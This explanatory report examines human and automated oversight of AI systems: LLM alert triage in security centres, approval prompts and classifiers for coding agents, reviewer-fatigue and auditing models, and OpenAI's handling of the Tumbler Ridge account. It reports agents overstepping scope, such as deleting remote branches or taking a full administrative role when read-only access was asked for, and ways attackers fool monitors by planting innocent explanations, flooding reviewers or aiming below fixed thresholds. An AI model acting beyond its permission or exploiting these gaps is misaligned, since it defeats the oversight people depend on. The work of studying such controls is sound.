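In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also removed every alert about 31% to 44% of the attacks, so analysts never received them. This happened to more attacks when attackers planted innocent explanations in fields they controlled, such as a note that the activity was routine maintenance. After reinforcement learning, a small model wrongly closed 43% to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%.

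Limiting the model's authority helped. In the full system, high-risk alerts go straight to analysts, and the model can close others only when it is very confident. In the first three simulated environments, 80% of the attacks that the system detected reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model closed none of the 25 that it decided. With so few cases, the true rate of wrongly closed attacks could be as high as 11%, and in three new environments the model closed four. The full system detected 61% of attacks in the first three environments and 57% in the new ones, but only 17% of attacks of types that Canale hadn't used for tuning.

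There is little evidence from real SOCs to compare with these simulations. Only a small share of the 87 main studies that Ndichu and colleagues reviewed took place in working SOCs. According to *REFINE* (2026), an earlier study found that analysts mostly use language models to understand alerts, not to decide what to do with them. That may be the safer use for now, and the analysts in Moosmann's study needed the most help with explanation.

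### Applying these lessons to AI agents

A SOC usually can't pause an intruder while an analyst reads the alerts, but the program that runs an AI agent can hold a proposed action. This matters because an agent could delete every remote branch within seconds, and a monitoring team that took three and a half hours to respond could only help with recovery. Holding an agent is also less disruptive than most SOC emergency measures. It usually delays one task, while disconnecting a server interrupts everyone who uses it. Fear of disruption leads SOCs to avoid automatic blocking, but it is a weaker argument against brief holds on agents.

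Risk-based alerting could work for an agent's session much as it does for a machine. For example, a detector might be slightly suspicious of a web page the agent has read, and the agent might then open a file of passwords and prepare an upload to an unfamiliar address. Each event alone might not justify a block, but their combined risk could justify holding the upload. The score could use only what had happened so far, and the method lost most of its advantage under that condition in tests by Uetz and colleagues. It might suit agent sessions better, since all the events belong to one task, but this would need testing. As with other alarms on long runs, the operator would need to set the threshold using whole harmless runs.

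Agents can leave better records than intruders do, because the program that runs an agent can save the user's request, every tool result and every command in order. Operators have to keep those details even if they show analysts only a summary. At the supercomputing centre, the monitoring software merged scanning alerts into summaries that omitted the list of targets, and researchers had to recover the targets from connection logs that the centre deletes after two years.

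The records don't show whether the user wanted an action, and a monitoring team may not know either. A company that monitors its customers' agents is much like an outsourced SOC, which can recognise unusual activity but may know little about the business reasons for it. The company would do better to send questions about permission to the user and reserve its own analysts for signs of an attack.

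Exclusions will probably accumulate around agents as well. When a user tells a coding agent always to allow a certain command, that permission works like an exclusion, and the user no longer has occasion to reconsider it. Because the program records each action, the operator can let the permitted commands run and still check them with the detector in the background, without alerting anyone, which SOCs often cannot do. If the detector starts to flag commands under an old permission more often, or flags a new kind of command, the operator can ask the user whether the permission should still apply.

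## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Analysts in a security operations centre read alerts that a detector has already selected. Coding agents, however, often ask users to approve one command after another before any detector has objected, and nearly all of these commands are harmless. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people notice the harmful ones.

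### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

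The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Both stopped 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
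| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for testers to recognise too. A system that ran a command only if both the tester and the classifier approved it would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

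Under escalation, a person makes the final decision on whatever the classifier flags. If the testers had made the same decisions when reviewing those commands, they would have stopped only 137 dangerous commands, or 13%, and released the other 800 that the classifier flagged. People would presumably check a command more carefully if they knew a detector had flagged it, but the experiment didn't test that.

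The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not be the whole explanation. Testers who approve everything quickly probably also get through more prompts, so unless the study placed the dangerous command at random, the late group could contain more careless people. Even the early rate is far below the 54% that a reviewer needed in the worked example for escalation to ever be the best response.

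Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the average whether some testers are much better than others at noticing such commands. Every tester may have had roughly a one in seven chance of noticing, or one tester in seven may read every prompt carefully and would nearly always notice. In the second case, an organisation could find those people and give them the reviews. Showing each person several dangerous commands would have distinguished the two explanations.

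### How far the result goes

Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making that product the default. It didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the classifier blocked in this experiment, so the comparison covers missed dangerous commands but not false alarms. However, auto mode's false alarm rate on employees' traffic was low.

The testers had little to lose, because they were working on somebody else's code in a disposable environment, and some may have assumed that nothing there could cause real damage. But people who know they are being evaluated may also be more careful than usual. It is hard to say which effect was larger.

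The choice of commands matters more. A clearly dangerous command is dangerous for almost any user, so recognising it takes little knowledge of what the particular user wanted, which suits a classifier. Auto mode missed most of the unsafe actions on the deliberately ambiguous requests that Ji and colleagues used. On those requests, the user knows which branches count as old and no detector does, but the experiment doesn't measure that advantage. Willison also pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of even the clearly dangerous commands run.

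Finally, these prompts were routine, and no detector had selected them. Reviewers had to notice one dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is hard. The results may not apply to a reviewer who receives three requests a week, each with a reason for suspicion.

### What users approve and reject

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March. This rate alone is weak evidence that many people approve by reflex, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do. If one command in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and a 3% refusal rate would look overcautious. The experiment is much better evidence because the right answer was known.

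The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may well read plans more closely than command prompts, because plans appear less often and describe the work in terms they care about. They also have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another design. The gap between the rejection rates for plans and commands suggests that people pay more attention to rarer and more meaningful questions, but it doesn't measure how often they would catch a dangerous step.

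Many users have turned off some or all approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files and judged that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of the 105, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to decide, and a few reports fell into both groups. These reports can't show how often approval works, because people don't usually report deletions they prevented. They do suggest that users more often never get a prompt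 than read one and miss the danger.

Uninformative prompts are a separate problem from fatigue. In the study's example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. An attentive reviewer would learn no more from that prompt than a tired one. In one incident inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Auto mode caught the mismatch, which a user could have caught only by knowing what that role permits.

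*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows, and that those who watch the agent's output and interrupt when necessary also review its requests less closely. The first hypothesis fits the decline Anthropic measured. The second would mean that a casual approval isn't always negligence, because some people supervise by watching the work. But the agent could still delete the remote branches before anyone watching interrupts.

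### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

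Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode. People who keep manual approval may do so because they work on riskier systems, and that alone could produce more serious harm. A session in manual mode may also include commands that nobody reviewed because the user's own rules allowed them without a prompt.

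Comparing only flagged sessions can also make equally safe modes look different. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 sessions in every 100,000 cause serious harm in both modes, and that the pipeline flags all 10. If it flags 160 manual sessions in total but 420 auto mode sessions, perhaps because longer runs contain more that could trigger a flag, the harmful share is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode. These match the published percentages, even though the modes in this example are equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm per session, or per action, across all sessions. Random assignment to the two modes would resolve the remaining problems with the comparison.

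The comparison still counts against the defence that people approve actions carelessly in tests but are careful when their own systems are at risk. At least some of the actions people manually approve in real work cause serious harm that they didn't ask for.

### Reviewers who see only flagged actions

One remedy is to ask people only about the actions that a detector flags as suspicious. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, included a version of this in an experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, for example by buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

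One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand, letting eight run and referring ten, including all seven that overstepped, to the participant. A third group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Asked about every action | Asked about flagged actions | Own standing rules |
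|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Filtering did not make people better at refusing. The second group blocked slightly less overreach than the first, although 70% of its requests were for actions that overstepped, compared with 39% in the first group. Yan didn't test the difference in blocking for significance, and it is small enough to be due to chance. The second group also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8.

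A filter might help more in practice, for two reasons. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the filter could not help by reducing fatigue. The requests also used the same neutral wording in every group, so people were not told that a model had found the action suspicious. They might respond differently if the detector passed on its reason with the case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which referring selected cases to people detected about 15% more than having them oversee everything, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

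Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but an unrequested purchase isn't comparable to a destructive command. Some people may have been glad of the extra purchase. Of those asked about every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. But some approvals contradicted people's stated preferences. In 56 cases, members of the third group were asked to approve an action that they had said before the task the assistant should never take, and they approved it in 24.

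Participants in that group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Those who picked "ask" as a cautious middle setting had in effect chosen to decide later, under worse conditions. The group reported feeling as much in control as everyone else. The experiment doesn't show why they approved more, because the requests they received depended on the rules they had written, and Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended. The result was similar without the late additions.

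In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), the prompts describe what an action would lead to, which might help with commands like `python3 setup.py`. These clearer prompts brought no improvement for violations that built up over several steps. An automated gate cut the unsafe effects that occurred by about 40 percentage points without any human input. The paper concludes that people are most useful where the monitor can't decide, and suggests telling them exactly what evidence is missing. Only 20 people used each interface, so the comparisons are imprecise, and according to the paper, professional reviewers who seldom see a violation may behave differently.

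There is hardly any evidence about the dedicated human safety reviewers a company would rely on. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity on Anthropic's most-used internal platform reaches such reviewers, and it found no published test of how well they judge the cases they receive. The closest evidence comes from security operations, where the 12 analysts in Moosmann's study judged most alerts correctly but could seldom explain why.

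### When the agent has already made its case

A reviewer who has worked with an agent all afternoon has also been reading its explanations. The reviewer sees all of them, but auto mode withholds them from its classifier.

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) measured how strongly an agent's views carry over to the expert using it. Fifty people experienced in causal analysis used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options, such as measuring crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had to argue honestly, and the participants didn't know about the coin flips.

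Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, participants who had already taken a side switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed.

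Both options were reasonable, so none of these people made a mistake, and the study doesn't measure how often experts would approve something dangerous. Resisting a good argument for a harmless choice doesn't make an expert a better safeguard. The study used one task with synthetic data, the participants were new to the subject of farming, and the researchers had instructed the agent to take sides. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, though the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations.

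The study casts doubt on the idea that an expert's approval is an independent second opinion. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents the result as a problem for human oversight of AI-assisted work. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Turner recommends having the agent explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. An approval prompt could similarly give the strongest reason to refuse. The request could also go to someone who hasn't read the agent's case, though that person would know less about the task.

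### Reasons to keep a person in charge

Although users catch few dangerous actions in routine approval prompts, there is still reason to consult them, because they may be the only ones who know what a request meant. When Yang, Zhou and colleagues added one sentence about scope to ambiguous requests, the share of out-of-scope actions that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 67% to 8%. A user could supply that sentence at the start, without having to stay alert through dozens of prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* likewise suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before a task begins.

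The stakes of an action also matter. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how the average tester did partway through a stream of prompts. An engineer who sets aside ten minutes to check one database migration is doing a different task, and probably has the backup plan at hand.

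Accountability is another reason to ask a person for approval. A named person can explain a decision, answer for it and change how the team works. But it is only fair to hold that person responsible if they had a real chance to notice the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who mostly lack the tools for it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills they would need. If they are right, asking users for approval can shift the blame to them without making the action any safer.

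European law requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and halt the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

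These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them when it amended the AI Act in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures. The starting date for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). High-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own safety laws, follow in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary coding agent would probably fall outside both groups.

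*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act does too little about design and context as causes of the bias. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session supports the second criticism, because reminding reviewers about the bias doesn't reduce the number of prompts they face. Article 14 requires effective oversight but sets no minimum catch rate, so a company could train its reviewers and give them a stop button without knowing whether they catch dangerous actions.

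*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad actions into the stream of approval requests and measuring how many the reviewers catch under their normal workload. The planted actions have to resemble real ones and be harmless if approved. The tests needn't be large. If reviewers catch 22 of 30 planted actions, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 56% to 86%, and the lower end is just above the 54% in the worked example. The paper also recommends giving reviewers the authority to pause an agent, revoke its access and roll back its work.

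## When more escalation makes review worse: a simulation of limited attention

In a June 2026 simulation by Turan, each case that reaches the reviewer uses up some of their attention, so an operator who escalates more can end up catching fewer harmful actions. The expected-cost example assumed instead that a reviewer catches the same share of harmful actions however many cases came before.

### A reviewer who tires

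Turan's 125 labelled actions are things a coding agent might do, such as installing a package or deploying to a test server. Of these, 54 are ambiguous, 23 are disguised or adversarial, and 12 look alarming but are harmless, such as deleting a folder of downloaded packages.

A guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases, and a language model scores the rest. The guard allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the others, with these penalties:

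| Turan's label | Actions | Penalty if allowed | Penalty if escalated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 42 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 31 | 50 | 1 |

Escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty because the scores didn't cleanly separate dangerous actions from safe ones, and allowing one action that should be blocked adds more to the penalty than escalating all 42 safe ones.

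That result assumes that the reviewer always decides correctly. Turan then simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, the catch rate falls by 0.02 with each review until it reaches a floor of 0.2. For review number ℓ, it is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

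Turan varied the guard's threshold and measured how many dangerous actions got through, either because the guard allowed them or because the reviewer missed them. The dangerous actions are the 83 that need approval or should be blocked.

| Capacity C | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Let through when everything is escalated |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
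| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, escalating everything lets about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions through, and escalating 64% lets through about 35. At the lower rate, the guard allows some dangerous actions itself, but the reviewer is fresher for the rest. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 who receives everything does slightly better than one with a capacity of 25 at the best escalation rate.

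Because attention is limited, someone could also exploit the sheer volume of requests.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In the simulation, which involved no people, harm first falls and then rises as escalation increases. Turan acknowledges that this U-shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve.

The effect of escalating more also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, a safe action does harm only if it is reviewed before a dangerous one. If the reviewer took the highest scores first, the extra cases would come last and couldn't tire the reviewer before a riskier case. Escalating everything would then catch at least as many dangerous actions as any lower escalation rate. An operator whose cases can wait may therefore gain more from sorting the queue than from shortening it. The order of the test set may also explain part of the published gap. With a capacity of 25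 and dangerous actions spread evenly through the queue, the formula gives 52% let through at full escalation, not 57%.

The labels are the judgement of one author, Turan. The cautious and pragmatic reviewers mentioned earlier and a third focused on compliance agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.52), and their majority matched Turan's label 74% of the time. All three are personas of a language model, so human reviewers might have a quite different kappa.

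The simulation also treats all 83 dangerous actions alike, although 52 of them only need approval. If a tired reviewer approves a deployment to a test server without reading the request, the simulation counts it as a dangerous action let through, even though a careful reviewer might have approved it too.

The simulation's least realistic assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches every dangerous action. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% to 5% during a session, so even at the start they caught a smaller share than Turan's reviewer does when exhausted. If we scale the whole curve down so that a fresh reviewer catches 17%, the escalation rate hardly matters. With a capacity of 25, the best rate is still 64%, but it lets 90% of dangerous actions through, compared with 93% at full escalation.

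People do better when they know what to look for, but they still make mistakes. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on over 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands. The game warned players about threats, and about a third of the commands were threats, but the average player still missed one in three. Players improved over the first few commands before getting worse towards the end, whereas Turan's reviewer starts at their best. The game's time limit may partly explain the late decline.

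### When reviewers' time is scarce

Reviewers may check less under pressure even if they never tire. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that reviews drafts produced by AI. After a quick look, a reviewer estimates the probability that a draft contains an error, and checks it properly only if that probability is above

θ / (κK)

Here θ is the cost of a unit of reviewer time, including the delay to everything else in the queue. K is the loss if an error escapes, and κ measures how quickly checking reduces the risk. The boundary between allowing and escalating in the expected-cost example, C/(hL), has the same form, where C there is the cost of a review. In the queueing model, however, θ rises as the queue grows.

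In one worked case, drafts arrive at the same rate but more of them are risky. Risky drafts take longer to check, so the queue grows, θ rises from 0.43 to 1.32, and the threshold for checking rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. Reviewers also spend less time on the drafts they check. The formulas imply that they stop once the remaining risk falls to the threshold, so the chance that a checked draft still contains an error also rises from 10.6% to 32.9%. This happens even though the team is busy only 62% of the time, up from 50%.

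Rest wouldn't help these reviewers, because they are already making the best use of their time given the harm delays cause. More reviewers or fewer risky drafts would help. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes errors are accidental. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that adversaries who learn a fixed threshold can aim just below it, and suggest making some inspections random.

### Limiting the errors that escape review

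*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for limiting the share of an AI system's errors that nobody reviews. The operator chooses the limit, such as 10%. An auditor reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold, plus a random sample of the rest, say 5%.

Each error the auditor finds in the random sample raises the threshold, so that the auditor reviews more, while each error found among the low-confidence decisions lowers it slightly. With these settings, the upward step is 170 times as large as the downward one, mainly because each error in a 5% sample represents about 20 errors, most of which nobody saw.

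Gibbs and colleagues prove that the share of errors that escape review approaches the limit as errors accumulate, whatever the data look like. Poor confidence scores lead to more audits, but they don't break the guarantee. The gap between the actual share and the limit is at most

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η controls the size of the steps, γ is the sampling rate and n is the expected number of errors. If η and γ are both 0.05, a guarantee to within five percentage points needs 800 errors. When one action in 1,000 is harmful, that means 800,000 actions and at least 40,000 audits.

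The method is therefore better suited to frequent errors. The researchers tested it on two sets of model responses. People had judged 30% of the first set and 21% of the second unsafe. All three versions stayed close to the chosen limits on the first set, but two went slightly over on the second.

The guarantee also assumes that the auditor is always right. If the limit is 10% and the auditor catches a share h of the errors they review, the share that gets through is

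0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − h)

This is 19% for an auditor who catches 90%, and 88% for one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. The operator might not notice, because if the auditor misses errors equally often at every confidence level, the threshold settles where it would with a perfect auditor and the records appear to be on target.

The method also doesn't limit the auditor's workload. If the AI system gets worse, the auditor may have to review more cases, and would then catch a smaller share of the errors if Turan is right about fatigue. With a given detector, an operator can set the share of errors that escape review or the number of reviews, but generally not both.

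### Review budgets and planted tests

A review budget fixes the number of reviews. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and period. The operator then tracks measures such as queue age, review time per case and how often reviewers overrule the system. If the load exceeds the budget, the operator slows the agents, pauses less important ones or adds reviewers.

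In Turan's model, adding a reviewer can stop more dangerous actions than adjusting the threshold. Suppose two reviewers, each with a capacity of 25, split all 125 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly between them. By the formula, 23% of the dangerous actions get through, compared with 52% for one reviewer.

The budget also limits the choice of threshold. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a false alarm rate of 1% on a million harmless actions produces 10,000 reviews. At two minutes each, that is 333 hours of work. A team with 40 hours could handle 1,200 false alarms, so it would need a false alarm rate of at most 0.12%. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that limit takes about 2,500 independent harmless cases, according to the sample-size formula for thresholds.

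Some approval requests are easy to avoid. The approval system in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) merges identical retries and allows at most one pending request per session and three per user. Users can also approve similar actions in advance, which is riskier. In one simulated test, advance approval cut the rate of successful attacks from 20% to zero when the approver paid attention, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver was careless, because one careless approval covered later actions.

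To measure how many reviews a person can do well, an operator can plant known-bad actions, as described earlier, both early and late in the working day and compare the catch rates. The measured curve can then replace the one Turan assumed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also suggests replaying real cases that someone has already judged with plenty of time, to see what reviewers miss under a normal load.

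Measuring fatigue takes more planted cases than measuring an average catch rate. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%, the operator needs about 80 early cases and 80 late ones. A reviewer who handles 50 requests a day, one of them planted, would need 160 working days to see all 160. Combining results from the whole team is therefore more practical, although it hides differences between reviewers.

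Planted cases also make dangerous requests less rare, which may keep reviewers more alert. So the catch rate may fall below the measured rate if the operator stops planting cases.

### When the queue is full

Once there is a budget, the operator needs a rule for cases that exceed it. They can wait, or the system can block or allow them. Waiting is enough for a short burst. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a cap on the hours reviewers work per period. Under this kind of cap, the remaining work becomes backlog. If a team has 100 hours a week and receives 110 hours of work, the backlog grows by 10 hours a week. After ten weeks, a new case waits a week for review. If demand keeps growing, waiting only postpones the choice between blocking and allowing.

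How long a case can wait depends on the action. Old branches do no harm overnight, so a request to delete them can wait until morning. An agent's request to disconnect a compromised server needs a faster decision, because the delay may cause more damage than a mistaken disconnection.

To include the delay in the expected-cost example, suppose the user waits D minutes for each escalated case, on top of the two-minute review. With the example's other numbers, escalation is never the best response if D is above 13.5. The system should then warn or block at the same probabilities as with the example's weak reviewer. This rule is better than blocking or allowing the whole overflow, but it requires calibrated probabilities. Without them, an operator could allow actions that are easy to reverse and block the rest.

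In *SARC*, a proposed design for controlling agents, Besanson (2026) compares the wait for review with the time in which an action can still be undone. If the wait is longer, the operator should add reviewers, escalate less or block by default. Besanson warns that allowing actions by default makes escalation useless under load. MAS-Guard has a similar risk when its automated checks miss their deadline.

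*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) instead proposes responding to a large number of escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the agent's permissions should reduce the reviewers' load, but requiring a second approver would add to it when the team is already overloaded, unless that person comes from outside the team.

The operator must also decide how much to stop while a case awaits review. If the agent continues with steps that depend on the action, a refusal may come too late. If every agent stops, one doubtful request delays unrelated work. It is usually enough to hold the action and the steps that depend on it, and to reject an approval if the situation has changed since the request.

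A rule for full queues can fail without anyone noticing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes building an approval queue for actions that only a person could authorise. An audit later found that some scripts let actions through when a required component was missing. Operators should test the queue by filling it, switching off a component and refusing a request, then checking that the action doesn't run.

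## OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge: a flagged account that was blocked but not reported

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT account. Human reviewers examined it, and the company banned it without telling the police. On 10 February 2026, the account holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, Canada.

This case involves a person chatting with a model rather than an agent running commands, so a block could prevent less. Auto mode can keep branches from being deleted by blocking the command, but OpenAI's ban ended the conversations without giving the company any control over what the user did away from the computer. Only someone outside the company could act on that risk, so the relevant response is a referral, in which the company reports a user to the police.

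### What OpenAI has stated and what others have reported

OpenAI's main explanation is a letter that its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), sent to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. After the automated system detected the account, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. OpenAI banned the account but didn't find the "credible and imminent planning" that it then required for a referral. After the user's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account and shared it with the police.

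OpenAI also said it had considered alerting Canadian authorities, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The RCMP, Canada's national police force, confirmed that the company contacted it after the attack.

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the internal debate. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed the account. Some saw signs of possible real-world violence and urged senior managers to contact the police, but management decided against it.

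British Columbia's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended contacting the police. According to Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the lawsuit attributes this claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal. The lawsuit and the newspaper report may therefore rely on the same people, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources.

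If the reports are right, the important disagreement was among people, after the detector flagged the account. The strictest-verdict rule would have led to a referral, because at least one employee wanted one. But with a dozen reviewers, that rule would let the most worried reviewer decide nearly every case.

### The second threshold

According to OpenAI, detection and the first level of escalation worked as designed. A more sensitive detector would probably not have changed the outcome, because the case had already reached people who could refer it outside the company. The outcome depended on a second threshold, the one for making that referral.

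The attack came about eight months after the ban, so even in hindsight it isn't clear that the reviewers misapplied the requirement that violence be imminent. The requirement itself may have been at fault. It makes sense for an emergency call, when the police have to act within hours, but it works badly with a ban. If a company bans a user as dangerous but doesn't report them because violence doesn't seem imminent, it stops seeing that user's conversations when it would most want to know whether the danger is growing.

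The second account shows another limit of bans. OpenAI had a system for identifying people who return after a ban for violent activities, but it missed this user. O'Leary doesn't say when the user opened the second account or what they used it for, so we can't tell whether the ban just moved the same conversations to the new account. Unless the company links the two accounts, a returning user starts with a clean record, and even risk-based alerting would miss the connection.

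OpenAI also had no access to some signals, such as the worrying activity on the gaming platform Roblox that The Decoder mentions. The two companies could not easily have combined their information, but the police could have if both had reported what they knew.

### The changed referral criteria

O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had begun to revise its criteria several months earlier, with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. Such experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria are also more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with ChatGPT. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

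The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

The letter still describes the standard as an "imminent and credible risk", but the evidence that can meet it has changed, which leaves more to the reviewers' judgement.

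OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today is weak evidence that the new criteria are better. The company made the statement after learning what the user had done, and almost any looser rule would cover the known case. We would learn more from knowing how many other accounts from June 2025 the new criteria would refer. OpenAI could estimate this by having reviewers apply the criteria to a sample of old cases without knowing how they ended.

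### A referral that led to an arrest

IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes another case, in which OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages. Officers checked on the woman, who had saved many harassing and threatening messages from him, and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation.

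*챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that the man had named a target, a method and a deadline. His case would probably have met the old criteria too, so it doesn't show that the new ones catch people the old ones would have missed. It does show that the police can add strong evidence that OpenAI doesn't have, in this case the woman's saved messages. The man had told ChatGPT that he had bought several guns, but his lawyer later said he owned none, so parts of a conversation can be false even when the threat deserves attention.

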